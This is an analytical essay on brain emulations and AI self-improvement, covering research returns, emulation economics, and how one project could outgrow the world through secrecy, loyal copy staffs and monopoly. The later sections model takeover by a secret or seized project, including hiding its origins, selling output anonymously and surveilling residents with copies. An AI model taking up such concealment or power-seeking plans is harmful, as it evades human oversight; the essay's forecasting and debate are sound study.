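With λ = 0.5 and N equal to ten million researcher-years, the project in the example should work on emulations until the stock reaches five million, which takes about five months if every researcher counts in full. It then has 22 million researchers, who finish the AI in about another five months. The original million would have needed ten years if they had started on the AI immediately without becoming cheaper to run. If the AI needs fewer than 20,000 researcher-years, the project should start on it at once. Hardware makes the switch to AI work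 happen sooner but doesn't change the stock at which it should happen.

Nobody would know N in advance, and it makes sense to put some researchers on a problem early when its difficulty is unknown. Duplicated effort is another reason to do so, because the first thousand researchers on a neglected line of research achieve far more than the last thousand on a crowded one. Some of the work on emulations would also contribute to designed AI.

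Once the AI can do research, the project will move its hardware from emulations to AI as soon as AI produces more research per unit of hardware. From then on, the returns to improving designed AI are what matter, and they may be quite different from the returns to improving emulations. For example, the emulation loop could have λ = 0.5 and slow down year after year, while the AI loop could have λ = 1.2 and speed up. An intelligence explosion can therefore follow emulation even if improving emulations never comes close to causing one.

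*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) analyses a related case, in which AI helps to improve only one of two algorithms that a system needs. If the computation the two require adds up, overall efficiency A follows 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂, where A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two algorithms. Growth speeds up and then stalls, because progress on the easier algorithm soon stops helping once the other accounts for nearly all the computation. This could easily happen inside emulation software. If half the computation goes on modelling neurons and half on passing signals between them, even a neuron model that needed no computation would only double overall efficiency. A stall in emulation progress would not hold back designed AI, however, because either can do the research without the other.

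### Fast minds and slow experiments

An emulation project could avoid much of the duplication by running its researchers faster instead of adding more. If running costs are roughly proportional to speed, as Hanson estimated, hardware for a million researchers at human speed can instead run 5,000 at 200 times human speed. Those 5,000 do 200 times as much thinking as a human-speed team of the same size.

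In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate that, on their central assumptions, software progress would be 2.8 times as fast with 30 times as many researchers and 5.5 times as fast if the researchers instead thought 30 times as fast.

Faster thinking yields much less than a 30-fold gain because research also needs experiments, which take computing time. Suppose a human team spends 90% of its time thinking and 10% waiting for computers. If everyone thinks 200 times faster and the computers stay the same, a task that used to take 100 days takes 10.45 days, 10 of them spent waiting. The team is then less than ten times faster, and no increase in thinking speed can take it past ten. If the team had originally spent only 1% of its time waiting, it would become about 67 times faster.

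The researchers could wait less by running smaller experiments or thinking harder about which ones to run. The main dispute about a software intelligence explosion, one that needs no new hardware, is how far they can replace computing time with thought.

Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of substitution of 1, which means that a fixed percentage increase in labour can always make up for a given percentage reduction in computing power. In their formula, research input is the product of the square roots of labour and experimental computing power, so a thousand times as much labour gives about 32 times as much research input. If the elasticity were 0.5 and the two inputs started out equally important, a thousandfold increase in labour would not quite double research input, and no further increase could more than double it. An explosion on fixed hardware would then soon run out, whereas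 with an elasticity of 1 it could continue for a long time.

The evidence doesn't decide between them. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Davidson and Houlden report that AI researchers interviewed for the forecast *AI 2027* thought they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. This suggests that good researchers can adapt to a tenfold cut, but a workforce a thousand times larger would have a thousandth as much computing power per person, and nobody has experience of that. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would improve algorithms more than tenfold.

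Eth and Davidson respond to the bottleneck argument in a piece published by Forethought. They argue that algorithmic improvements have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient too. If that continues, the same hardware can run more and more experiments.

A finding by Hans Gundlach and colleagues counts against this. They estimate that algorithms for the first stage of training have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones, so many improvements may help only on bigger machines. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula in which algorithmic improvements stop helping once they get ahead of the computing power used for training. They also offer a more hopeful explanation, which is that researchers may have looked for algorithms that suit large machines because they expected larger machines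 every year, and might have looked for other kinds if the supply of hardware had been fixed.

Experiments could settle much of this. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. They also suggest a cheaper option, which is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

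In an emulation project, a shortage of computing power would probably slow research on designed AI more than research on making emulations more efficient. The main experiment in the efficiency research is to run a simplified emulation and check that the person is still sane. When emulations need a tenth of the computing power, these tests do too, so the same hardware can run more tests as well as more emulated researchers. Better emulation software doesn't reduce the computing power needed to train a designed AI, even if the AI's designers are emulations.

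### Estimates of the returns to research

Davidson and Houlden define returns as the number of times software doubles when cumulative human research doubles. They call this r, but it is the same quantity as λ. They estimate it from headcounts, so it already includes duplication. They count software as having doubled when an improvement is as useful as being able to run twice as many copies of the AI.

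Their estimate starts at 1.4, based on data from the research group Epoch AI on the efficiency of training image-recognition systems. They raise it to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable models, and then to 4 to account for techniques applied after the main training run. They then lower it to 3 because the supply of computing power for experiments would no longer be growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have ever-larger machines to invent algorithms for, and to 1.2 because returns tend to fall as a field matures. They give a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and a chance of about 60% that progress would at first accelerate.

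The central estimate of 1.2 is close to the threshold of 1. It comes from raising the original figure of 1.4 nearly threefold and then cutting the result by 70%. Only the 1.4 is based directly on measured research inputs and outputs, and those are from one field. The adjustments are sensible, but an equally careful person could have made slightly different ones and ended up below 1.

To estimate how fast progress would be, Davidson and Houlden simulate a company that has replaced each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. A company with 1,000 researchers would then have the equivalent of 900,000 at human speed, close to the million in the emulation example. Their formula for research implies that software progress would be 15 times faster. They instead use a median speedup of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because earlier AI systems would already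 have found the easiest improvements.

With the central figures, each doubling of software takes about 3.4% less time than the one before. If returns stayed at 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about eleven months. In the simulation, returns instead fall steadily to zero as software approaches a ceiling, dropping below 1 a sixth of the way there. Progress then slows but is still much faster than today.

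In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden consider a wide range of assumptions. Over the whole range, they find a roughly 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of recent AI progress into one year, and a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. They say nobody should trust the exact numbers. The weakest input is the ceiling on software improvement, which they place six to sixteen orders of magnitude above the software of the first fully automated researchers. They reached that range largely by listing ways human learning could be more efficient and guessing the gain from each. In an online discussion of the paper, one of the two agreed that the range should be much wider, which would give more weight to very dramatic explosions.

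They also tested what happens if each new generation of AI has to be trained from scratch, and the training time has to halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles. The results hardly changed, because the simulated company uses some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs.

### How close present AI research is to the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI research already speeds itself up enough to keep accelerating without more people or computing power. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration" and reserve "intelligence explosion" for the stricter case in which capability becomes infinite in finite time.

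Their general condition uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. They add up the elasticities for the two routes by which better algorithms affect the rate of further improvement. The first is direct, since past discoveries can make new ones easier or harder. The second is through AI capability, since better algorithms make better AI, which does more research. Growth accelerates if the total is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

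Shulman's equation is a special case in which the direct route contributes 1 − 1/λ and the route through the emulated workforce contributes 1. The total exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds 1.

To apply the condition to present-day AI, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into three factors whose product has to exceed 1:

- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both have been tripling every year, which gives a return of 1.
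- The response of capability to algorithmic efficiency is about 6.5. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. A model's score rises by about 6.5 points when the computing power used to train it grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power.
- The response of research effort to capability is almost unknown, so they work out what it would have to be. The answer is about 15% more research effort for each point on the index.

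One point is the difference between Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, so acceleration would be self-sustaining if switching from the first to the second made Anthropic's research 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which is about 9% per point over the 16 points gained since early 2025. They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and conclude that present AI research is below the threshold but may be getting closer to it.

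This conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate by Anson Ho that algorithmic efficiency has been growing tenfold a year when every source of improvement is included. If that estimate replaces the tripling and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7%, which the 9% gain exceeds. But if the engineers had really become only twice as productive, the gain would be about 4% per point, well short of either threshold. Research effort may also be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, which would mean a lower return and a higher threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to running internal coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months.

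They also raise the possibility that AI might become very good at the narrow task of improving algorithms, where results are easy to check, without improving much at anything else. Progress in algorithmic efficiency would then accelerate with little effect on the wider economy. This possibility hardly arises with emulations, because an emulated engineer is a whole person, and software that makes her cheaper to run lowers the cost of everything she can do.

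### Which figures apply to emulated researchers

Most of these numbers describe trained networks. Some apply to an emulation project's work to make emulations cheaper, and others would matter only once emulated researchers started working on designed AI.

| Estimate | For work on cheaper emulations | For designed AI built by emulations |
|---|---|---|
| Progress speeds up 2.8-fold with 30 times the workers and 5.5-fold with 30 times the speed (Davidson and Houlden) | Applies fairly well, since emulations are copies of people and can run fast | Applies fairly well |
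| Labour and computing power contribute equally to research (Davidson and Houlden) | Probably too pessimistic, because tests become cheaper along with emulations | Applies if the AI is a trained network |
| Returns to research of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6 (Davidson and Houlden) | Too high, because it includes gains in capability | Applies if the field still resembles today's |
| Each generation of AI needs a new training run (Davidson and Houlden) | Does not apply, because an existing mind can move to better software | Applies |
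| Software has six to sixteen orders of magnitude left to improve (Davidson and Houlden) | Does not apply, because the aim is to run the same mind for less | The four to ten orders beyond human learning apply |
| 15% more research effort per index point (Cunningham and colleagues) | Does not apply, because the emulated person's ability stays the same | Applies only after the AI can do research itself |

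The returns figure can be adapted very roughly for emulations by removing Davidson and Houlden's two upward adjustments. These account for better minds, whereas an emulation project that only cuts costs gets the same minds for less money. Without these adjustments, the starting figure of 1.4 falls to about 0.6 after the two cuts for fixed hardware, and to about 0.4 after the cut for a maturing field. Even this may be too high, because the starting figure refers to training costs, while running costs are what matter for an emulation project. Davidson and Houlden assume that halving training costs reduces running costs by a factor of only about 1.4, which would halve the returns again. The plausible range for emulations is then about 0.2 to 0.6, but this relies on data about image-recognition software, which may not apply to brains.

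All of these values are below 1, so the emulation loop would slow down instead of exploding, but it would start very fast. In the example with a million researchers, a stock of 10,000 researcher-years and the square-root rule, returns of 0.2 to 0.6 raise efficiency by a factor of 2.6 to 56 in the first year. Even at the low end, the project could run 2.6 million researchers on its original hardware and assign all of them to designed AI, where the returns may well be higher.

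## Economic theory: growth, wages and competition among emulations

So far, we have assumed that the emulation project improves itself while the rest of the world stays the same. In an economy full of emulations, everyone else would be growing quickly too. This affects who would pay for designed AI, what it would compete with, and whether one project could use it to outgrow everyone else.

### Hanson's growth model

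A modern economy can double its machines in a few years, but not the people who work with them, so each extra machine adds less than the one before. A writer at the Niskanen Center describes human-level AI as closing the loop of economic growth, because an economy could then use its output to add workers as well as machines.

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, put this idea into equations. He had announced a first draft in September 1998, in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, a post to a mailing list. Output in the model is

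Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

where A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including factories, roads and education. The exponents give the effect of each input, so 1% more labour raises output by α%. Labour is the sum of human workers and machines that can replace them, and these machines cost the same per unit as ordinary computers.

While such machines are too expensive to use, the economy's steady growth rate is

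g = (a + α·n + γ·p) / (1 − β − γ)

Here a is the growth rate of general technology, n is the growth rate of the human population, and p is the rate at which computer prices fall. The denominator accounts for reinvestment, since more output buys more capital, which produces more output. Once machines can do any job and are cheap enough to use, labour is also something that output can buy, and the growth rate becomes

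g = (a + (α + γ)·p) / (1 − α − β − γ)

Human population growth no longer appears in the formula. Labour's exponent now multiplies the rate at which computer prices fall and also shrinks the denominator, and both effects raise growth.

Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He assumes that the population grows by 1.5% a year and general technology by 1%, and that computer prices halve every two years, which makes p about 35% a year. The first formula gives growth of 4.3% a year and a doubling time of 16 years, much like the real economy. The second gives 45% a year and a doubling time of 18 months. The number of machine workers doubles about every ten months, faster than output, because each one keeps getting cheaper.

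General technology improves no faster than before. The tenfold increase in growth comes entirely from producing new workers as quickly as the economy can pay for them.

### Where a doubling time of one month comes from

Hanson uses a figure of one month, far shorter than eighteen months, when he estimates how soon AI would follow emulation. The one-month figure comes from a separate argument in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, where he supposes that the next jump in growth will be as large as those that came with farming and industry, which were between 60-fold and 250-fold. He concludes that the economy would double in "somewhere from a week to a month", but dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months.

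The growth model can also produce a doubling time of a month if its assumptions change. The first three results in the table are Hanson's, and the last two follow from his formula. When the exponents rise, general technology has to grow more slowly for the model to still match present growth.

| Assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Hanson's central values | 18 months |
| The same, but some jobs stay exclusively human, with an exponent of 0.05 | 27 months |
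| All three exponents 20% larger | Under 6 months |
| All three exponents 28% larger | About 1 month |
| Central exponents, but computer prices halve every five weeks | About 1 month |

The 28% increase takes the sum of the exponents from 0.77 to about 0.985. Doubling every input then almost doubles output, instead of raising it by 71%. Hanson notes that growth theorists often favour constant or increasing returns, so this isn't an extreme assumption. But it brings the denominator so close to zero that small changes have enormous effects. If the exponents add up to 1, there is no steady growth rate, and growth keeps accelerating.

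Hanson finds the same sensitivity when he lets technology improve with production experience. Lowering the exponent on exclusively human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 then cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 steady growth is no longer possible. The model can therefore produce a doubling time of one month, a doubling time of six months, or continual acceleration, and we can't use it to predict which will happen.

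Hanson also assumes that producers can make any kind of capital instantly and that it never wears out. But real factories take time to build, and a new worker needs a new computer even if copying her software takes a second. *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay on how AI could speed up physical production, tentatively estimates that robots built with current technology could double in number in about a year. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which asks how fast a fully automated economy could grow with current production methods, gives benchmarks that imply a doubling time of roughly six to ten months. In a comment on a later part of that series, one reader said his own design for a self-copying machine shop also took about a year to double, but only about five weeks when he made everything five times smaller.

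For the economy to double every month, it therefore seems to need new production methods as well as new workers. Emulations might invent those methods, in which case the economy would double every year or so at first and speed up later. Until then, research that needs only existing computers could move much faster than the economy.

### Wages fall to the cost of hardware

Suppose a computer that can run one emulated accountant rents for $1 an hour, and the accountant earns $30. Anyone with the right to copy her makes $29 an hour from each additional copy, so the number of copies grows. As it does, accounting gets cheaper and computer rents may rise. Copying stops being profitable only when an hour of accounting pays about as much as an hour of hardware costs.

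In Hanson's model, the yearly wage ends up at (I + p)·P, where I is the interest rate, P is the price of the hardware that runs one worker, and p is the yearly rate at which that price falls. This equals the owner's yearly cost for the hardware: interest on the purchase price plus the value it loses as newer machines get cheaper. Wages therefore halve every two years along with computer prices, even though the economy is growing ten times faster than before.

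As her wage falls, an emulation can keep running at the same speed, because her main expense is the rent on her hardware, which falls just as fast. But she can't save anything. A human who lives on wages would be much worse off, because food and housing might not get cheaper as fast. Humans who own a constant share of the capital would become rich very quickly.

A commenter on *Ems Like Alters?*, a post on Hanson's blog, doubted that emulations would stay poor. In Malthus's theory, rents go to whoever owns the scarce resource, which was land. The commenter thought the scarce resource in an emulation economy would be the template, so a template's descendants could collect the rent if they owned the rights to it. This is true as long as the template has no close substitutes. But if the second-best accountant does 98% as much work per hour, the best one can't charge more than about 2% above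 the cost of hardware.

### How one template displaces another

A human accountant who is 2% better than her colleagues earns a little more than they do, but she can't take all their jobs because she has only so many hours in a day. An emulated accountant with the same advantage can take them all because she can be copied. If her copies produce $1.02 of work from an hour of hardware and everyone else's produce $1.00, her owners can offer $1.01 for the hour, and nobody else can afford to match it.

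Shulman worked through the consequences in "'Evicting' Brain Emulations", a post he wrote the day after Hanson published *Emulations Go Foom*. At first, templates would improve because projects scanned more people. Later, education would matter more. An emulation on subsistence wages can't afford to spend thousands of hours learning a new computer language, and it would be wasteful for every copy to learn it separately. An investor would therefore pay for one copy's education, duplicate the graduate, and collect repayments from the duplicates' wages.

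Training one emulation and then copying it could be enormously profitable. Suppose a course takes 5,000 subjective hours, and a million copies of the graduate then work 2,000 hours each. If the course makes them 1% more productive, the gain is worth 20 million hours of work. At a thousand times human speed, the student would finish the course in five hours of clock time. Investors would keep paying for more training until competition had used up most of the gain, and each new group of graduates would outbid the previous one for hardware.

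Emulations may receive little of the wealth their work creates, because investors can choose among many people to scan and many emulations to train, and hardware owners can rent to anyone. Shulman expected most emulations to live at subsistence level and to know that a better template would probably soon price them out of existence.

### Groups of copies, and what competition removes

The displaced accountants lose to competitors who are better at accounting, and they might also lose to emulations who are no better at it but don't mind being deleted. Shulman starts from this possibility in his work on self-sacrificing groups of emulations, which he calls superorganisms.

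Shulman notes that a person's productivity varies a great deal with tiredness, distraction and boredom. A superorganism could save an emulation at her most productive moment, start a new copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. He estimates that this could multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. Emulations who want to keep living would also have to run through their tired hours, making them far more expensive in a market where a 2% difference is enough to lose everything.

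A superorganism could also copy its best-trained emulations selectively with less difficulty, because the failed copies accept deletion. To pay for such experiments, it has to stop others from copying the improved minds without permission and avoid making so many copies that their wages fall to subsistence. Ordinary emulations would need courts to enforce these restrictions, but members of a superorganism could agree to limit their numbers because they share the same goals.

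It may not be hard to find people suitable for such a group. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of the philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone with that view might think that being deleted and restarted from last night's copy is no worse than forgetting an evening.

Competition would also influence which values survive among emulations. Suppose one emulation takes two hours of leisure for every ten hours of work, and a rival takes none. The first has to pay for twelve hours of hardware with ten hours of earnings, so she needs to be 20% more productive to survive. Among humans, rest partly makes up for the lost working time because people work better afterwards. That advantage mostly disappears if an owner can restore a rested copy at any time.

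Nick Bostrom's essay "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), as Shulman summarises it, warns that unrestrained competition among emulations could largely remove happiness, conscious experience and humour from the future. Shulman adds that owners might have to adopt alterations that raise productivity even if they risk insanity or a change of values, because refusing could push a lineage below subsistence.

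The same pressure makes work on cheaper emulations more likely to turn into work on designed AI. If replacing one circuit with a short program saves 5% of an emulation's hardware, rivals who make the change can outbid owners who refuse.

### What designed AI has to compete with

Employers would treat a designed AI as one more template. They would use it when it could do more with an hour of hardware than an emulation could, and it would displace emulations just as emulations displace each other.

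Cheap emulated labour makes the early stages harder for designed AI than they are in a human economy. A program that needs $20 of computing to do an hour of clerical work saves money if a human clerk costs $50 an hour. If an emulated clerk costs $1 an hour, the program isn't worth using until it becomes more than twenty times cheaper. This weakens the incentive to build mediocre AI, including AI whose sales might have paid for better AI.

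Falling hardware prices don't help designed AI catch up with emulations. In the later versions of his model, Hanson ranks jobs by how large an advantage humans have in them, and computers take over the jobs with the smallest human advantage first. They then take over more jobs largely because their hardware gets cheaper and human brains don't. In one of his examples, they go from 25% to 75% of job types in four years. But emulations run on the same hardware as designed AI, so cheaper computers help both equally. Designed AI gains jobs only if its software improves faster than emulation software, which is also improving.

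Software would first replace emulations in tasks that brains do inefficiently. Ordinary software already does arithmetic and searches databases with a tiny fraction of the computing power an emulation would need, and emulations would use it as a tool. Designed AI would probably then spread to routine work with clear right answers, leaving emulations with tasks that require broad judgment.

While emulations still do most jobs, even an extremely efficient AI program has a limited effect on the economy. With Hanson's central exponents, an AI that does a tenth of labour's tasks with a thousandth of the hardware raises output by about 19% before any reinvestment, the same as an AI that does every task with half the hardware. The second AI would be far more valuable to a company that wants to replace whole workers, and far more threatening to emulations.

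A 19% increase in the output of a very large economy would still be very valuable. Hardware owners would pay for it because they could earn more from the same machines, and employers would pay because they could undercut their rivals. The research would also take only a small share of the economy's labour. If designed AI needs ten million researcher-years, a society of a billion emulations running at human speed could do the work in a year with 1% of its labour.

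High interest rates are a limited obstacle to designing AI, because the value of success grows with the economy. If investors can double their money every month by making more emulations, a year-long research project has to return about 4,000 times its cost. But by then the economy has also grown about 4,000-fold, and so has the value of replacing a fixed share of its workers. A general replacement for emulated labour would therefore be worth waiting for, though a program for one small task might not be. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, argues that the world's wealth, rather than people's patience, limits investment when growth is this fast. Designed AI would then compete for money with new computers and factories, but investors would probably still fund a project with such a large possible return.

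Cheap emulations raise the standard that AI has to meet, but they also lower the cost of research and increase the reward for success. I think the lower cost and greater reward outweigh the higher standard only if people expect the research to succeed.

### Whether emulations would resist replacement

In his eviction post, Shulman imagines millions of copies of a programmer named Alice, who live on a Google server farm and specialise in one programming language. A new language replaces it, and emulations named Bob, who know the new one, offer to do the work for less. The Alices know that Google will soon evict them. Shulman asks whether they would accept this peacefully or use politics and violence to get the capital they need to survive. Many other emulations expect the same fate and might join them.

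Hanson replied in "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap" that people in poor societies have often accepted death and extreme inequality, and that owners could take precautions. They could introduce better versions slowly, use separate hardware for copies that will become obsolete at the same time, and train each group of copies in several trades so that the group survives the loss of one trade. They could choose minds with no history of revolt, even in simulated tests. Other copies of the same person could own the hardware and decide to switch it off. Owners might also have to promise copies a retirement in slow, and therefore cheap, virtual reality.

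In a 2016 Econlib post on slavery in *The Age of Em*, Bryan Caplan gives another reason to expect emulations to be obedient. Humans would at first decide which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies wake up in, so self-interested creators could select docile personalities.

Some of these precautions would also help prevent resistance to designed AI. If it takes over one task at a time, the emulations it displaces would lose their work at different times and might not organise. But training a group in several trades only helps while some trades are left. Eviction by a better emulation pits Alices against Bobs, but a general AI threatens both, which gives them a new reason to cooperate. Superorganisms might be the most effective opponents, because their members accept deletion for the sake of the group but have no reason to accept the end of the group itself.

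They could also own part of the AI. An emulation with a share in the project can live on her returns after she loses her job, and a superorganism that invested early could become very rich. Emulations on subsistence wages can't buy shares, so opposition would come mainly from them. Refusing to work on AI wouldn't achieve much, because a project needs only one capable template willing to do the research. Opponents would have to stop the project by law or by force in every country with enough computers.

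Shulman also argued that if owners can control emulations well enough to evict whole lineages, they can control them well enough to create a singleton. Hanson answered that repossessing hardware and checking employment records are a long way from totalitarian rule. He is right that one doesn't automatically lead to the other, but a project that can reliably select and test obedient workers has solved one of the main problems of running a large secret research effort.

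### Why one project might outgrow the economy

A local explosion requires a project to grow faster than everyone else for long enough to overtake them. Hanson doubted that owning the first cheap emulations would make this possible. Yudkowsky had argued in a comment that the leading project gets its emulated researchers at wholesale prices while others pay retail, and that this advantage compounds. Hanson replied that the true cost of using an emulation is the rent the project could have earned from her. If she costs $1 an hour to run and would rent for $10, using her for research costs the project $10, the same as it would cost anyone else. James Miller, another economist in the discussion, added that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed.

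Hanson's reply works in a competitive market, but the first project would have a monopoly. Renting out more emulations would lower the price of all of them, so one more would add much less than $10 in revenue. To maximise profit, the project would rent out emulations until one more would add only $1 in revenue, the cost of running it. It could then use more emulations for research at a real cost of $1 an hour each, while its competitors pay $10. This advantage disappears when rivals have equally cheap emulations and copying has pushed wages down to the cost of hardware. Miller's point depends on secure contracts, as Shulman noted, because lenders can't enforce repayment from a borrower who has become more powerful than the courts.

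The first project to build a designed AI capable of research could have the same kind of temporary monopoly, but in a world that is already growing quickly.

### A race against a growing world

Suppose a project starts with a millionth of the world's capacity for research and production. To match the world, it needs about 20 more doublings than the world has in the same period, because 2^20 is about a million. If the project doubles every d weeks and the world every D weeks, this takes

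t = 20 / (1/d − 1/D) weeks

The table shows the result for several doubling times.

| Project doubles every | Near-static world | World doubles every 18 months | World doubles every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week | 20 weeks | 20 weeks | 26 weeks |
| 2 weeks | 40 weeks | 41 weeks | 74 weeks |
| 3 weeks | 60 weeks | 62 weeks | 193 weeks |
| Month | 87 weeks | 92 weeks | Never |

A world that doubles monthly barely delays a project that doubles weekly, but it more than triples the time that a project doubling every three weeks needs to catch up. The estimate of 193 weeks for the slower project is too optimistic, because the world would double about 44 times in that period and become some 20 trillion times larger. It would almost certainly reach physical limits first, and the project might never catch up.

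An economy that doubles every 18 months, as in Hanson's central case, offers almost no protection from any of these projects. Neither does one that doubles every year, which is about what current production methods seem to allow. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* gives reasons to expect software to improve faster than physical production. Software work is entirely virtual, AI algorithms already double in efficiency every year or less, and robots take longer to make more robots than AI takes to make better AI. A project that improves mainly through software could therefore advance far faster than the rest of the world.

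The calculation also changes if the project benefits from the world's growth. If its software doubles in efficiency every three weeks and its hardware grows at the same rate as everyone else's, the hardware growth cancels out and the project catches up in 60 weeks, however fast the economy is growing. The 193-week figure applies only if the project's total capacity, including hardware, doubles every three weeks.

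However, a project that relies on software alone would have to make its software a million times more efficient than everyone else's. That is the low end of Davidson and Houlden's range for all the software improvement left to AI, and far more than anyone expects from making emulations run more efficiently. A national project that starts with a tenth of the world's capacity needs only a tenfold advantage. If its total capacity doubles every week while the world's doubles every month, it catches up in a little over four weeks. If its capacity doubles every three weeks, it takes about 32 weeks.

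A fast economy can therefore prevent a local explosion if the project starts small and grows only slightly faster than its surroundings, or if others can buy or copy its improvements and grow at the same rate. It gives much less protection against a project that already has a large share of the world's computers, or one whose AI improves several times faster than the economy and stays exclusive for a few months. Even in the 26-week case, fast rival emulations would have centuries of subjective time to respond, but that would help only if they found out what the project was doing or discovered the same improvements themselves.

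## Strategic analysis: leads, races and secrecy

A project that grows faster than the rest of the world overtakes it only by keeping its improvements to itself for long enough. In 2008 the debaters disagreed about whether the first owner of cheap emulations could do this and whether it would want to.

### What research costs the leader

Yudkowsky claimed that the leader gets research at wholesale prices. Hanson replied that the leader gives up the rent on every emulation it uses. In their reprinted exchange, he noted that if buying from yourself were a big advantage, firms would join large cooperatives to get it, but that in practice most conglomerates work better when broken up.

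This is good evidence about products such as steel or legal advice, which a company can sell without revealing how to produce them. Shulman thought emulations were different because rights to the design would be hard to enforce, so a project that sold the technology would soon lose its monopoly. He expected even a purely profit-seeking project to spend some time improving its emulations privately before selling the technology.

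Suppose an hour of emulated engineering takes $1 of hardware, and a human engineer costs $100 an hour. If the leading project rents out emulations for $90, its rivals can rent them too, and research costs everybody $90 an hour. The leader gets rich but gains no research advantage. If it keeps its emulations secret, it gives up $89 for every hour it could have rented out. But once it has accepted that loss, another hour of research costs it only $1, while its rivals still pay humans $100.

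Yudkowsky is therefore right that a project can have the advantage, but it must give up income to get it, so Hanson is also right that the advantage isn't free. Giving up the income makes sense if a longer monopoly is worth more than the lost rent.

Miller argues that a promising rival could borrow whatever it needed, but borrowing doesn't remove the delay in catching up. A rival with a billion dollars in loans would still have to spend it on human researchers, who take years to train. Investors also have to believe that the rival will catch up before the leader takes the whole market. Miller's point is therefore convincing when the lead is short, but much less so when it is long enough to matter.

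### Secret projects and seized projects

Shulman suggested ways for a secret project to pay for its hardware. Fast emulations could produce music, books and computer games, and an existing company could sell them online without saying where they came from. The project could also contact a few dozen billionaires and chief executives anonymously, and prove its capabilities by answering their requests immediately with complex, original text.

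Designed AI has since changed both plans. Customers would now assume that an ordinary AI system had made the books and music, which would help the project hide but also lower the price. The proof would no longer convince anyone.

Shulman didn't expect a private firm to get that far. He thought any American or Chinese president who understood the technology would nationalise it, and that governments were more likely to let private citizens own nuclear missiles than to leave such a firm alone. Hanson disagreed with the comparison because nuclear weapons are only useful for war. He argued that firms and nations would adopt emulations to cut costs.

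If a government seizes the project, the dispute about forgone rent matters much less. The country still gives up the goods and services the emulations could have produced, but governments regularly accept such losses to gain military power. A government can also assign the project a large share of the nation's computers without needing a lender. Its competitors would then be other governments, which don't need lenders either. Seizure therefore makes a private explosion less likely and a national one more likely.

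Either kind of project has to prevent leaks. Hanson believed that humans got so far ahead of chimpanzees largely because innovations could hardly spread between the species, whereas human projects leak all the time. Shulman answered that companies often keep technical secrets for months. He added that the Manhattan Project lost secrets to the Soviet Union because many of its scientists supported communism, but kept them better from Nazi Germany. On this view, how well a project keeps secrets depends on what its staff believe, and an emulation project could choose its staff unusually carefully.

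### A staff of loyal copies

A project could scan a few skilled and loyal people and staff itself entirely with their copies. Shulman called this an easy way to build cartels of unprecedented cohesion and scale. In his work on superorganisms, he describes how a project could check the copies' loyalty through psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of their software, and then preserve it by restoring them from saved versions. A state could fill its army, civil service and police with such copies, and might even have one copy to watch each of its other residents.

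Hanson first replied that profit-seeking projects would choose people for the wages they could earn, and that even copies might not be loyal to one another, since twins fight and ideologues split into factions. He gave a fuller answer in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a long post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He argued that organisms and small teams often share values closely but nations do so much less, which suggests that shared values are hard to maintain on a large scale. He added that people with identical values can still coordinate badly, and that property rights and contracts already provide most of the benefits Shulman described, and do so more easily.

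Hanson's best objection is that copies working on different tasks adapt differently, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A group that keeps returning to a single saved state would lose much of this knowledge.

That is a serious problem especially for a research project, because a scientist has to remember last year's experiments, while a guard can start every shift from the same saved state. Shulman suggests saving a new state after each period of learning and testing it before making copies. This might work, but the people who knew the most secrets would then be the ones who had changed the most since the original scan.

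Copies of one template also share its weaknesses, so if a rival finds an argument or a bribe that wins over one copy, it will probably win over many others. But the project only needs a few thousand or a few million copies to keep a secret for some months, which requires less than the worldwide harmony that Hanson doubts. He also concedes that copies with the same training would find it somewhat easier to agree on values. I think groups of copies would probably keep secrets better than human organisations do, though Shulman's case that they could hold together indefinitely is much weaker.

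### How speed stretches a lead

Months can be enough because a lead in clock time becomes longer in subjective time. If a project is L years ahead and its emulations run at s times human speed, they have s·L subjective years to work before the rival catches up. Salamon used the example of the atomic bomb, which the United States had four years before anyone else. A lead of that length would give emulations four thousand subjective years at a thousand times human speed, but only twenty at five times.

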